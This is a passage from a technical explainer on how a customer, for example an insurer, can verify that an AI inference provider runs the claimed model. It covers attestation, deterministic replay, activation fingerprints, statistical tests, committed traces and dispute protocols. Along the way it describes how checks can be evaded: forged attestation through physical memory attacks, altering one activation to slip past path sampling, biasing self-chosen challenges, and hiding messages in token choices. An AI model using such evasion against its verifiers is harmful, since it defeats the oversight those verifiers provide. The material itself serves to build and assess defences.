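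Most of this is avoidable. Recording a long sequence of commands and sending it as a single command removes much of the delay. So does copying each finished token back to the processor on a separate thread, because the GPU no longer waits for the copy. With both changes, a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU lost less than 1% in most tests. The worst result was a 6.5% loss, for long prompts with long replies.

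With several GPUs, encrypting the data they send each other causes a second slowdown that software can't remove. It mostly affects the reading of the prompt, so the percentage loss is large for short replies and very small for long ones. For prompts of about 1,000 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14% on replies of 256 tokens and 10% on replies of 512. The insurer's drafts run to about 400 tokens, so the headline figure of 1–3% would be too optimistic for its claims letters. Using four GPUs instead of eight halves the loss on long replies and keeps 94% of the speed. Training on eight GPUs loses more, about 10–13%.

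### Models too large for one server

Those figures all come from a single server. In confidential mode a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold 1,464 gigabytes. A model with two trillion weights at 8 bits each takes 2,000 gigabytes, so it needs a second server even without counting the memory used to store the conversation.

Normally a network card can copy data directly from a GPU's memory in one server to a GPU's memory in another. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. The encrypted link between a processor and a GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second, and adding processor threads doesn't speed it up.

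The effect depends on how much data the servers have to exchange. Large operators often read prompts on one group of machines and write replies on another, so they have to transfer the cache for every conversation. For the 96-layer model with the 9.6-gigabyte cache, the transfer would take about a second per request. Splitting the model between two layers would require sending only the hidden states, about 16 kilobytes per token, and might work quite well. Asad and Grunseid did not test more than one server.

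Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* concluded in May that confidential computing was generally not yet practical at scale for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. One proposed remedy, a standard called TDISP, would let a GPU or network card join the protected virtual machine directly, avoiding the detour. Intel plans such a feature, TDX Connect, but Tom's Hardware gives no release date.

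### Releasing the weights only to an approved machine

Attestation can also protect a developer from its customer. Suppose the insurer wants to run a closed model in its own data centre, so that no medical details leave the building. The developer won't let the insurer copy the weights, but it can send them encrypted and keep the key until attestation shows that the insurer's machine is running software that uses the weights without leaking them. NVIDIA describes this kind of key release, and its *Required Capabilities* adds that the system should withhold the key whenever the evidence does not match.

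The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is a proposed open format for the conditions under which model weights may be unlocked. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software measurements that may unlock them. The developer and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key service sends a single-use challenge, and the machine answers with attestation evidence that includes the challenge and a temporary public key. If everything matches the manifest, the service encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. A machine that forwards another machine's valid evidence therefore cannot decrypt the model key it receives. The machine must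 also renew its permission regularly, or else stop serving and wipe the key.

OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the format, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, custody while the model is running, and records of models derived from other models. In the example, a request gets the key if it has the approved measurement, but not if the measurement has changed.

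The suite tests whether the code makes the right decisions on made-up evidence. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the suite's certificates are synthetic, that it skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs, and that the public example runs the key service and the model server as one ordinary program with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 cases therefore shows nothing about a particular server. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE says it has also run the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies, which is better evidence, though it comes from the seller.

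An approved program that contains an export function can still export the weights after the release, because a measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. A software test also cannot show that a machine in production erases a key from its memory.

### Who has to be trusted

With attestation, the insurer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. If the maker certified a fake chip, or if someone stole the maker's root key, false reports would pass every check. The insurer also relies on the maker to find flaws and revoke old certificates.

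Some flaws can be fixed. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a weakness that let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports without touching the hardware. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A verifier can protect itself by rejecting reports from machines with outdated firmware.

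Physical attacks are a harder problem. In 2025 several research groups showed that someone with access to the inside of a server could defeat its protections. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October, a third attack, TEE.fail, also worked on current Intel and AMD machines, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that it could extract private signing keys. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also breaks GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the security of the protected virtual machine.

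The next attack came in September 2026, when De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that the encryption on Intel and AMD servers keeps memory secret but does not guarantee that it is up to date. On Intel TDX they used this to forge attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited, that the equipment costs under $200, and that no simple software patch can fix the problem. The attacker needs brief physical access and control of the server's software.

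Intel and AMD reply each time that they do not promise protection against attacks requiring physical access. Intel (2025) said so about TEE.fail, and AMD said it planned no mitigation. This position is reasonable if the concern is a hacker on the internet or another customer on the same cloud server. When TEE.fail was published, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory.

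It is much less reassuring for the insurer, because the party it suspects may own the server. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* relies on the platform operator for a correct launch but denies it access to unencrypted weights, keys and decrypted memory. Yet the operator has physical access to the machine for as long as it wants. A forged report could say that the approved model is running when a cheaper one is. A key stolen from one machine can also do damage well beyond that machine, because its signatures pass as genuine until the maker learns of the theft and revokes the key.

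The insurer can reduce its risk by choosing who holds the hardware. A provider that rents servers from a large cloud company controls the software but can't open the machines, so it would need help from the cloud company's staff to cheat. An anonymous volunteer in a layer-splitting network controls both the software and the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that people wrongly treat memory encryption, software attestation, and physical custody as one guarantee, and that custody needs its own verifiable statement alongside the attestation report.

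Nobody has a complete defence against a determined, well-funded operator. Participants at the *AViD Workshop* discussed sealed enclosures and tamper-detecting sensors, which make an attack harder. They thought a chip's reports would probably not be enough on their own against a hostile state that runs the data centre. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes accepting the hardware's signature only provisionally and letting anyone who reruns the model dispute the reply.

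## Recomputing a reply and comparing the results

Recomputing a reply needs no special chip. If the developer has published the weights, the insurer can rent a GPU, load them, give the model the same claims letter and compare the two drafts. This check often fails even when everybody is honest, because two runs of the same model can produce different text.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured how often a model's replies to the same prompt differ. The lab sent one short prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two of the 1,000 replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the replies had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace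 as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

Rounding differences affect reasoning models most, which write long chains of thought before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a tiny rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a wrong answer.

### Why honest runs disagree

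Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, but it doesn't explain why that order changes between runs. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU gets identical bits every time it multiplies the same two matrices. This is evidence against the common explanation that the order changes because the GPU's parallel cores finish unpredictably.

The lab traced the differences to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. A GPU does its arithmetic with small programs called kernels. To add up a long list of numbers, a kernel may split it into parts, sum each part on a different core and then combine the subtotals. Where it splits the list depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The wording of the insurer's draft can therefore change with the number of other customers online.

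Mixture-of-experts models may add another cause. They send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that if the server limits how many tokens an expert accepts, a token's route depends on what else is in the batch. The effect may be rare in current software. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), varied the neighbouring requests and found that their number could change a result but their contents never did.

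Different chips also round differently. Take the sum

$$65{,}504 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 0.001 \;-\; 65{,}504 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 0.001 = 0.002.$$

For the same calculation, NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.002 and its L40S returns 0. If the provider uses one and the insurer rents the other, their results will diverge even with identical software and batch sizes.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

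To remedy this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. To sum over 1,000 cached tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four parts of 250 because four cores are free, and into a different number of parts at another time. The lab's kernels always split them into pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

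The fix slowed the server down. On one GPU running an 8-billion-weight model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first repeatable version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when a busy server batches requests together, a single request that needs a repeatable answer forces the whole batch to use the slow kernels. In one test, this cut total throughput by 56%.

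Later systems keep the fast kernels and control how the server uses them. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work to fixed sizes, so a kernel always receives the same shape and splits it the same way. It produced 15–324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels, and works best when many requests arrive together and all need repeatable answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels are already repeatable, and that results vary because of the few batch-dependent values the software reads when it chooses a kernel. With those values fixed, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs.

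EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports an even smaller slowdown for EigenAI, which reruns results when somebody objects. In the company's own tests, 10,000 runs gave identical output with about 1.8% extra delay, and separate servers with H100 GPUs produced matching output.

Slow kernels are therefore no longer a good reason to refuse repeatable inference. But a batch-invariant server guarantees the same answer only on the same type of chip with the same software, so the insurer would have to copy the provider's setup.

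Cankaya argues that providers don't need special kernels. With unmodified serving software, repeated runs produced identical bits when the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were all the same, even on different physical cards. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the provider could log it as one extra integer for each pass through the model and let the verifier reproduce the pass later.

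The one exception was kernels that use atomic addition, in which every core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions is unpredictable. Cankaya found this in one older kernel for models stored at reduced precision. An 8-billion-weight model gave different results on repeated runs with that kernel and identical results with a newer one.

### Scoring a reply when the numbers don't match

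The insurer can't make its provider log batch sizes, and it may not have the right chip. It can still check the reply if it allows for small differences. It can feed the provider's reply through its own copy of the model and look at which token the model would have chosen at each position. If it generated a second reply instead, one different token would change the rest of the text. The model can also process the whole reply in one pass, which in practice gives three to five times the throughput of generating it.

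Token-DiFR, the first of two methods by Karvonen and colleagues, does this with a shared random seed. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as drawing from ranges. With the seed, the verifier can regenerate the random numbers and calculate how far the provider's token falls short of the winner:

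$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t),$$

where *ℓ* is a token's score, *g* its random number, *T* the temperature and *t* the token the provider returned.

In the insurer's example, scores of 1.79 for "approve", 1.10 for "reject" and 0 for "defer" correspond to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives 0.20, 0.90 and −0.30 to add to these scores. The totals are 1.99, 2.00 and −0.30, so the verifier expects "reject". If the provider returned "approve", δ is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "defer", δ is 2.30, which is very hard to explain by rounding.

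One token is weak evidence, because the provider's and verifier's tokens match more than 98% of the time in honest runs, and a slightly degraded model also agrees with the original on most tokens. The verifier therefore caps extreme values and averages δ over many tokens. To set the threshold, it collects scores from setups it considers honest and picks a value that at most 1% of them exceed. The provider doesn't have to store or send anything beyond the reply, as long as it accepts a seed from the customer and the verifier knows the provider's sampling procedure.

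The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally. For each token, the provider multiplies the hidden state by a random matrix that both sides can generate from a shared seed, which compresses thousands of numbers into, say, eight. The verifier does the same with its own hidden state and measures the distance between the two short lists. The method can detect a cheaper model even when the tokens match, because the activations still differ slightly.

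Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on three open models. The table gives their results for the hardest one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from several GPU setups as the baseline. Each entry is the smallest sample they tried that separated altered runs from honest ones with a score of at least 0.99, with false alarms held below 1%. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
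|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits instead of 16 | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Cached intermediate results at 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Random seed | 100 tokens | Does not check this |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 | Does not check this |

According to the paper's summary, Token-DiFR catches 4-bit weights with 300 tokens, but that figure is for a test with no limit on false alarms. With the 1% limit, the score at 300 tokens is 0.98. A single 400-token claims letter is therefore almost enough to detect 4-bit weights but far too short to detect an 8-bit cache. The insurer could pool 25 letters to reach 10,000 tokens, but this works only if the provider altered most of them.

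Detection also depends on the baseline. When the verifier had the same GPU type and software as the provider, even the temperature change showed up within a few thousand tokens. But one honest program produced differences on this model about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the baseline and say users have to decide for themselves which differences are acceptable.

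Providers also make mistakes, and these checks can find them. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault in its service had sometimes blocked the most likely token, causing Thai or Chinese characters to appear in replies to English prompts. Nobody found the cause for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar bug by picking a token at random 1% of the time. Averaging δ sometimes missed the bug because the other 99% of tokens were normal. Looking only at the most extreme values caught it within 10,000 tokens.

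Without the seed, a verifier can measure the average improbability of the provider's tokens under the reference model. This check needs five to ten times more tokens to detect lower-precision weights, and a provider with a degraded model can easily fool it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. In tests, this adjustment made the check little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

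### Fingerprints that travel with the reply

TOPLOC, an older activation method, saves the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden state, encoded as a polynomial to save space. Its original version used one threshold for every model, which Karvonen and colleagues say failed to detect small changes such as lower precision. With a threshold tuned to each model, TOPLOC also caught 4-bit weights within a few tokens. To detect an 8-bit cache very reliably when the provider and verifier had different GPUs, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25. For a 400-token letter, that is 12.8 kilobytes against 2.9, and both are small enough to be practical.

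Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to check the work of the untrusted machines that generated training examples for its model INTELLECT-2. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes checks that ran up to 100 times faster than the original generation. Validators could check a random selection of batches, reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones. To deter cheating when validators check 1% of batches, the penalty has to be more than 100 times what a machine saves by cheating on one batch.

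However, activation fingerprints show only that the right model processed a text, not that it wrote it. A provider could produce the text another way, run the genuine model over it once and send perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would take as much computation as the provider hoped to save. That seems slightly too strong, since they also say that reading a finished text is three to five times more efficient than generating it. A provider whose substitute needs very little computation might still save some. Token-DiFR prevents this, because the text also has to match the seed.

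Both methods need the weights, so the insurer can use them only for open models. Neither has been tested with speculative decoding, where the server would also have to record whether it accepted or replaced each guessed token.

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the insurer doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 tokens. Groq was close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow to the 8-bit one, as both had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably accounts for much of their difference, so a large difference doesn't mean that a company was cheating. A small one isn't conclusive either, because a dishonest provider could use the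 real model only for temperature-zero requests.

### Testing a provider without the weights

For closed models the insurer has only text to compare. It can buy replies from the provider and from the developer's own service, and ask whether both sets could have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as a standard statistical problem, the two-sample test. Its best-known version works by comparing similarities:

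1. Collect many replies to the same prompts from both services.
2. For any two replies, count the share of positions where they have the same character or token.
3. Average this similarity among the provider's replies (*a*), among the reference replies (*b*) and between the two groups (*c*).
4. Compute *a* + *b* − 2*c*. If the replies come from the same model, this is close to zero.

For example, with *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.42, *c* = 0.41 gives zero and *c* = 0.30 gives 0.22. The threshold above zero depends on the number of replies and the accepted false-alarm rate, often 5%. The project also released a million replies from five models, including low-precision and watermarked versions, so that others could develop better tests.

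A later method, the rank-based uniformity test, needs one reply per prompt from the provider but about 100 from a local reference copy of the model. It still can't reliably tell 8-bit weights from the original ones.

Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on such tests to audit unofficial resellers. One of them, LLMmap, sends an endpoint a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed this check. To measure the tests' reliability, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the claimed model was served and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At LLMmap's 3% rate, false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures.

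Some of the failures were blatant. What two resellers sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a difference that would be hard to spot in ordinary use. A customer who tested only with graduate-level science questions might not have suspected anything, because the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on them and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B 3.3%.

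LLMmap identified Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the right model at all three resellers, but the resellers' version scored only about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. An insurer drafting letters about medical claims would care more about that drop in accuracy than about whether the model's name was right. Each reseller agreed with Google on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. The similar rates might mean the resellers share a supplier, but Zhang and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause.

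The results of Model Equality Testing also depended on the questions. It rejected 11 of the 24 endpoints on the mathematics problems and 16 of the same 24 on the science questions. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint would pass on other tasks or a month later. A reseller can change models at any time, and four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote.

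### How many replies to recompute

A verifier with the weights doesn't have to recompute everything. If a provider substitutes a share *s* of its replies, and the verifier recomputes a randomly chosen share *r* of all *N* replies, the chance of recomputing at least one substituted reply is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s\,r)^N.$$

Suppose the provider swaps the model on 5% of requests and the insurer recomputes a random 1%. After 10,000 requests, the insurer will have recomputed about 100 replies, about five of them from the swapped model. The chance that it has recomputed at least one such reply is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

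This works only if the provider can't predict which letters the insurer will check, so the insurer should choose them after the replies arrive. The method is also much better at detecting widespread cheating than rare cheating. If the provider altered only ten of 10,000 letters, the insurer would have about a 10% chance of catching any of them.

The 99.3% also assumes a check that never makes mistakes. Suppose the check catches every substitution but also wrongly flags 1% of honest letters, so a single failure doesn't prove cheating. If the insurer waits for four failures before accusing anyone, it will wrongly accuse an honest provider about 2% of the time, and its chance of catching the cheating provider falls to about 84%. It would need a larger sample to get back to 99%. With exact replay, where honest runs match bit for bit, a single mismatch would be enough to start an investigation.

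When every check on a random sample of replies passes, the verifier can put an upper limit on the rate of cheating it might have missed. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calculates that 300 passing checks rule out a cheating rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of replies, so it is the same for small and large providers.

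### Replaying logs between rivals

That arithmetic is the basis of the MIRI proposal, a working draft from 2026 in which Cankaya describes how rival states could check each other's data centres. The verifier trusts none of the prover's servers, and the prover won't let weights or customers' messages leave the building. The system would work like this:

1. Small devices on the network cables, called taps, hash all the traffic that goes in and out of a group of AI servers. Only the hashes leave the building.
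2. The prover stores the traffic and keeps a list of what each part of it was, such as the reply to a particular request.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
4. The prover feeds the matching traffic, together with the information needed to replay it, into an isolated room in its own data centre.
5. At least three separate sets of computers in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the hashes and rerun the work.
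6. The room releases a result only if all of them agree. Both sides see exactly the same message, which normally reveals nothing except that the samples passed.

A machine that reruns the work could be compromised and repeat the prover's claimed answer. The design therefore gives it only the inputs, and a much simpler trusted device compares its output with the claim. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

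Exact replay matters more here than it does for the insurer, because a hostile prover can exploit any small differences the verifier accepts. It could hide messages in its choice among acceptable tokens, or add secret requests to a batch and blame the changed rounding on noise. Statistical checks can limit how much data leaks out this way but can't stop it. If the prover has to report the batch size and every bit has to match, it can no longer blame noise.

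The verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a full pass through a 4-billion-weight model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the matrix multiplications in training and inference. Neither result shows that replay takes little compute, and Cankaya calls the program an unoptimised proof of concept.

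The main objection is that everything the taps record has to match exactly, not just the model's arithmetic. Taps record network packets, and an operating system may divide the same reply into packets differently each time, which changes the hash. The prover could store every packet, or use special networking software that always divides data the same way. Cankaya says such software exists, but the research was still unpublished when the draft appeared. The same cables also carry file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic, and the verifier has to account for all of it. Cankaya asks readers how feasible that is.

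Major updates to GPU libraries shifted a model's hidden states by 1–5% in Cankaya's tests, so the room would need an exact copy of every software version the prover had used, including any kernels the prover wrote. The published tests cover only NVIDIA hardware, and a data centre using other chips would need its own emulator.

Even with all this in place, a mismatch wouldn't show what caused it, because a memory error, a bug in the replay program and a deliberate violation can all produce one. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how they will investigate a mismatch, and to test the system long enough to learn how often it fails by accident.

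## Committing to a computation and checking part of it

To recompute a reply, the insurer needs a second machine large enough to run the whole model, even if it checks only one letter in a hundred. A verifier can use a much smaller machine if the provider first commits to the entire computation. The provider records every intermediate value in a trace while the model runs, builds a Merkle tree over the trace, and sends the root with the reply. Later it opens only the values needed for a random challenge or a dispute.

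Because the root comes first, the provider has to commit to a complete trace before it knows which part will be checked. If it knew in advance, it could invent a few values that fit together and skip the rest of the work.

### Opening a random path

The protocol of Anchuri and colleagues treats a model as layers of neurons, each of which holds one number, its activation. Neuron *j* computes its activation from the neurons that feed into it:

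$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where *w* stands for the weights and *φ* for a simple fixed function. Suppose the incoming activations are 2, 1 and 3 and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2. The sum is 0.6. If *φ* turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, the activation is also 0.6, and a provider that reports 0.9 has made a mistake or is cheating. The check works like this:

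1. When training ends, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The provider runs the model and sends the reply with the root of the trace.
3. The client sends back a random number.
4. That number selects one neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
5. For every neuron on this path, the provider opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
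6. The client checks these values against the two commitments and recomputes each activation on the path.

Checking unconnected neurons at random works less well than checking a path of connected ones. Anchuri and colleagues found that two models differ mostly in their late layers, so many of the random checks would fall in early layers and pass. A path always crosses the late layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the client already knows.

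The method relies on a statistical assumption called trace separation, which holds that if two models give clearly different outputs, their activations differ in so many places that a random path will run into the differences. Nobody has proved this, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They then ran both on the same 3,522 dog pictures and compared their activations along 50 random paths per picture. The average difference along a path was never below 0.070, even though both copies recognised dogs well. The researchers also compared the basic version of Llama-2-7B, an open language model, with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. Over 25 short texts, the average difference grew from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267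 in the last.

They also tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B. In one attack, an optimiser searched for activations that would produce a chosen output. Across about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations never came closer than 0.373 to the real ones. In another attack, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to fit, which reduced the difference to 0.031. Both numbers measure the distance to the honest trace, which the client never sees. The client tests only whether each activation follows from the ones before it, and a trace far from the honest one can still pass that test at almost every neuron. The experiments therefore support the assumption but don't give a detection rate.

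A dishonest provider can exploit this by running the real model, changing one activation in a middle layer and computing everything after it correctly. Only that one neuron fails the check. If the layer has *N* neurons, a random path finds the altered one with probability 1/*N*, which is about 0.02% for the 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B's hidden state. Detecting the change with 99% probability takes about 19,000 paths, which together would open about 99% of the layer, so the client might as well recompute all of it.

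For language models, Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. They claim only that the check detects a provider that ran a noticeably different model. This is the insurer's main worry, but the Llama experiment tested only a fine-tuned version of the model, and a provider is more likely to substitute a lower-precision copy.

The protocol gives up this much soundness to save time. On a gaming GPU, committing to a Llama-2-7B trace of about 50 million numbers took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a path took 12.4 milliseconds. zkLLM, which proves every operation cryptographically, took 388 seconds and 2.4 seconds for the corresponding steps. However, the path check sends 3.4 megabytes of data, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. About half of that is weights, because the client holds only a commitment to them. Every check therefore reveals a little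 of the model, which is a problem only if the developer hasn't published it.

The client also has to choose the random number itself. Many protocols save a round of messages by computing this number from the prover's commitment. If that were done here, a provider could make trivial changes to its trace until the path missed the altered neuron. Each attempt would have a 4,095 in 4,096 chance of success, so the first would usually work.

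### Checking the layers that matter most

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) commits to activations with polynomials instead of hashes. The prover arranges a layer's activations in a grid and finds a polynomial that equals the corresponding activation at each grid point. It then evaluates the polynomial, in encrypted form, at a point that nobody knows. This produces one short value that commits the prover to the whole grid, and the prover can later prove the value of any entry with a short proof. Using a polynomial in several variables makes the fitting faster. Fitting 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds in a single row and 0.125 seconds in a 64-by-64 grid.

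Their verifier selects blocks of the model instead of following a path. It asks for random entries in those blocks and recomputes each one from the opened inputs and its own copy of the weights. The same error changes the output far more in some blocks than in others, so the verifier scores each block's sensitivity beforehand and concentrates on the most sensitive ones.

If the verifier always checks the top-scoring blocks, a provider that knows the scores can cheat in the others. Such a provider escaped detection every time, but only 4% of its attacks changed the output. When the verifier chose blocks at random, about 20% of attacks escaped detection, and 11% both escaped and changed the output. The verifier can mix the two strategies.

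| | Anchuri and colleagues | Baser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
| Provider's extra time | 5.8 ms | 98.6 ms |
| Verifier's time | 12.4 ms | 12.2 ms |
| Data sent per reply | 3.4 MB | 880 bytes |
| What the verifier holds | A commitment to the weights | The weights |

The extra 98.6 milliseconds is under 1% of the ten seconds the 13-billion-weight model took to run. Across a range of attacks, Baser and colleagues detected 96%, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, the activation fingerprint that Prime Intellect used. For 4-bit weights, the figures were 90% and 62%. But they ran TOPLOC with fixed thresholds, a weakness that Karvonen and colleagues had already corrected, so the advantage in accuracy is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The clearer gain is that their verifier needs no GPU, whereas TOPLOC's has to run the whole model.

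The scheme also depends on a one-time setup that creates the secret point. Anyone who kept a copy of that point could open a commitment to false values, so several parties would have to generate it together. The verifier can also miss any change that stays within the rounding tolerance or sits in a block it didn't select.

### Settling a dispute by recomputing one step

If two providers run the same request and give different answers, a referee can find out which is right with very little computing, provided at least one of them is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described this method, called refereed delegation, in 2013.

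Suppose the insurer sends a letter to two providers, the computation has 1,024 steps, and the cheating provider's first wrong result is at step 700. Both commit to their traces. They agree on the input, step 0, and disagree on the final result, step 1,024, so somewhere in between there is a first step where they differ. The referee finds it by repeatedly comparing the midpoint:

| Round | Step compared | Do the two traces match? | First difference lies in steps |
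|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

After ten rounds, the referee computes step 700 from its inputs, which both sides agree on. Whoever reported a different result loses. Doubling the number of steps adds one round, so a trillion steps would take 40 rounds.

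The search could go wrong if the traces differed early on and then happened to match at a midpoint. Anchuri and colleagues prevent this by storing a hash of all earlier values with each value, so that once two traces differ, they never match again. They prove that the correct claim then always wins if one of the two parties is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their claims agree and no referee is called in.

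The method needs arithmetic that gives identical bits everywhere, or an honest provider could lose a dispute over rounding.

Blockchain companies were the first to use the method widely. Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, accept a result by default and run this search only if somebody challenges it in time. In 2024 Conway, So and colleagues proposed opML, which does the same for AI inference. Chan and colleagues, who designed a competing system, estimate that opML costs about $0.06 per query, plus an average of $2.50 for each dispute, and say the period for challenges is typically seven days. Anchuri and colleagues say the opML proposal included no experiments. The wait is a serious drawback for the insurer, which can't recall a letter after a week.

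Verde (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to machine-learning programs. According to Wang and colleagues, the referee recomputes only the operation where the results diverge, such as a single attention head. Comparing whole operations instead of single additions takes fewer rounds but leaves the referee more to recompute. Chan and colleagues propose comparing layers first and then the matrix multiplications inside the disputed layer. For a model with 80 layers and ten multiplications in each, this would take about 11 rounds, and the referee would then multiply two large matrices. Anchuri and colleagues narrow the dispute to a single neuron, which takes more rounds but leaves so little arithmetic that almost any computer could be the referee.

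### How large a deposit has to be

Disputes happen only if someone reruns the work, and rerunning every request would double the computation. Most designs therefore audit a small share of requests and require each provider to put down a deposit, which the provider loses if an audit catches it cheating.

Suppose cheating on a request saves the provider an amount *s*, an audit happens with probability *p*, and a cheater who is caught forfeits a deposit *D*. The provider gains *s* for certain and loses *pD* on average, so cheating doesn't pay if

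$$p\,D > s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D > \frac{s}{p}.$$

If cheating saves a provider $0.001 per request and 1% of requests are audited, the deposit must be more than $0.10. Chan and colleagues assume that a caught cheater also loses the saving, which lowers the threshold to $0.099. They put the cost of a 70-billion-weight model at $0.90 per million tokens and that of an 8-billion-weight model at $0.10. At those prices, a provider that substitutes the smaller model for the larger one saves $0.001 on about 1,250 tokens, or roughly three claims letters.

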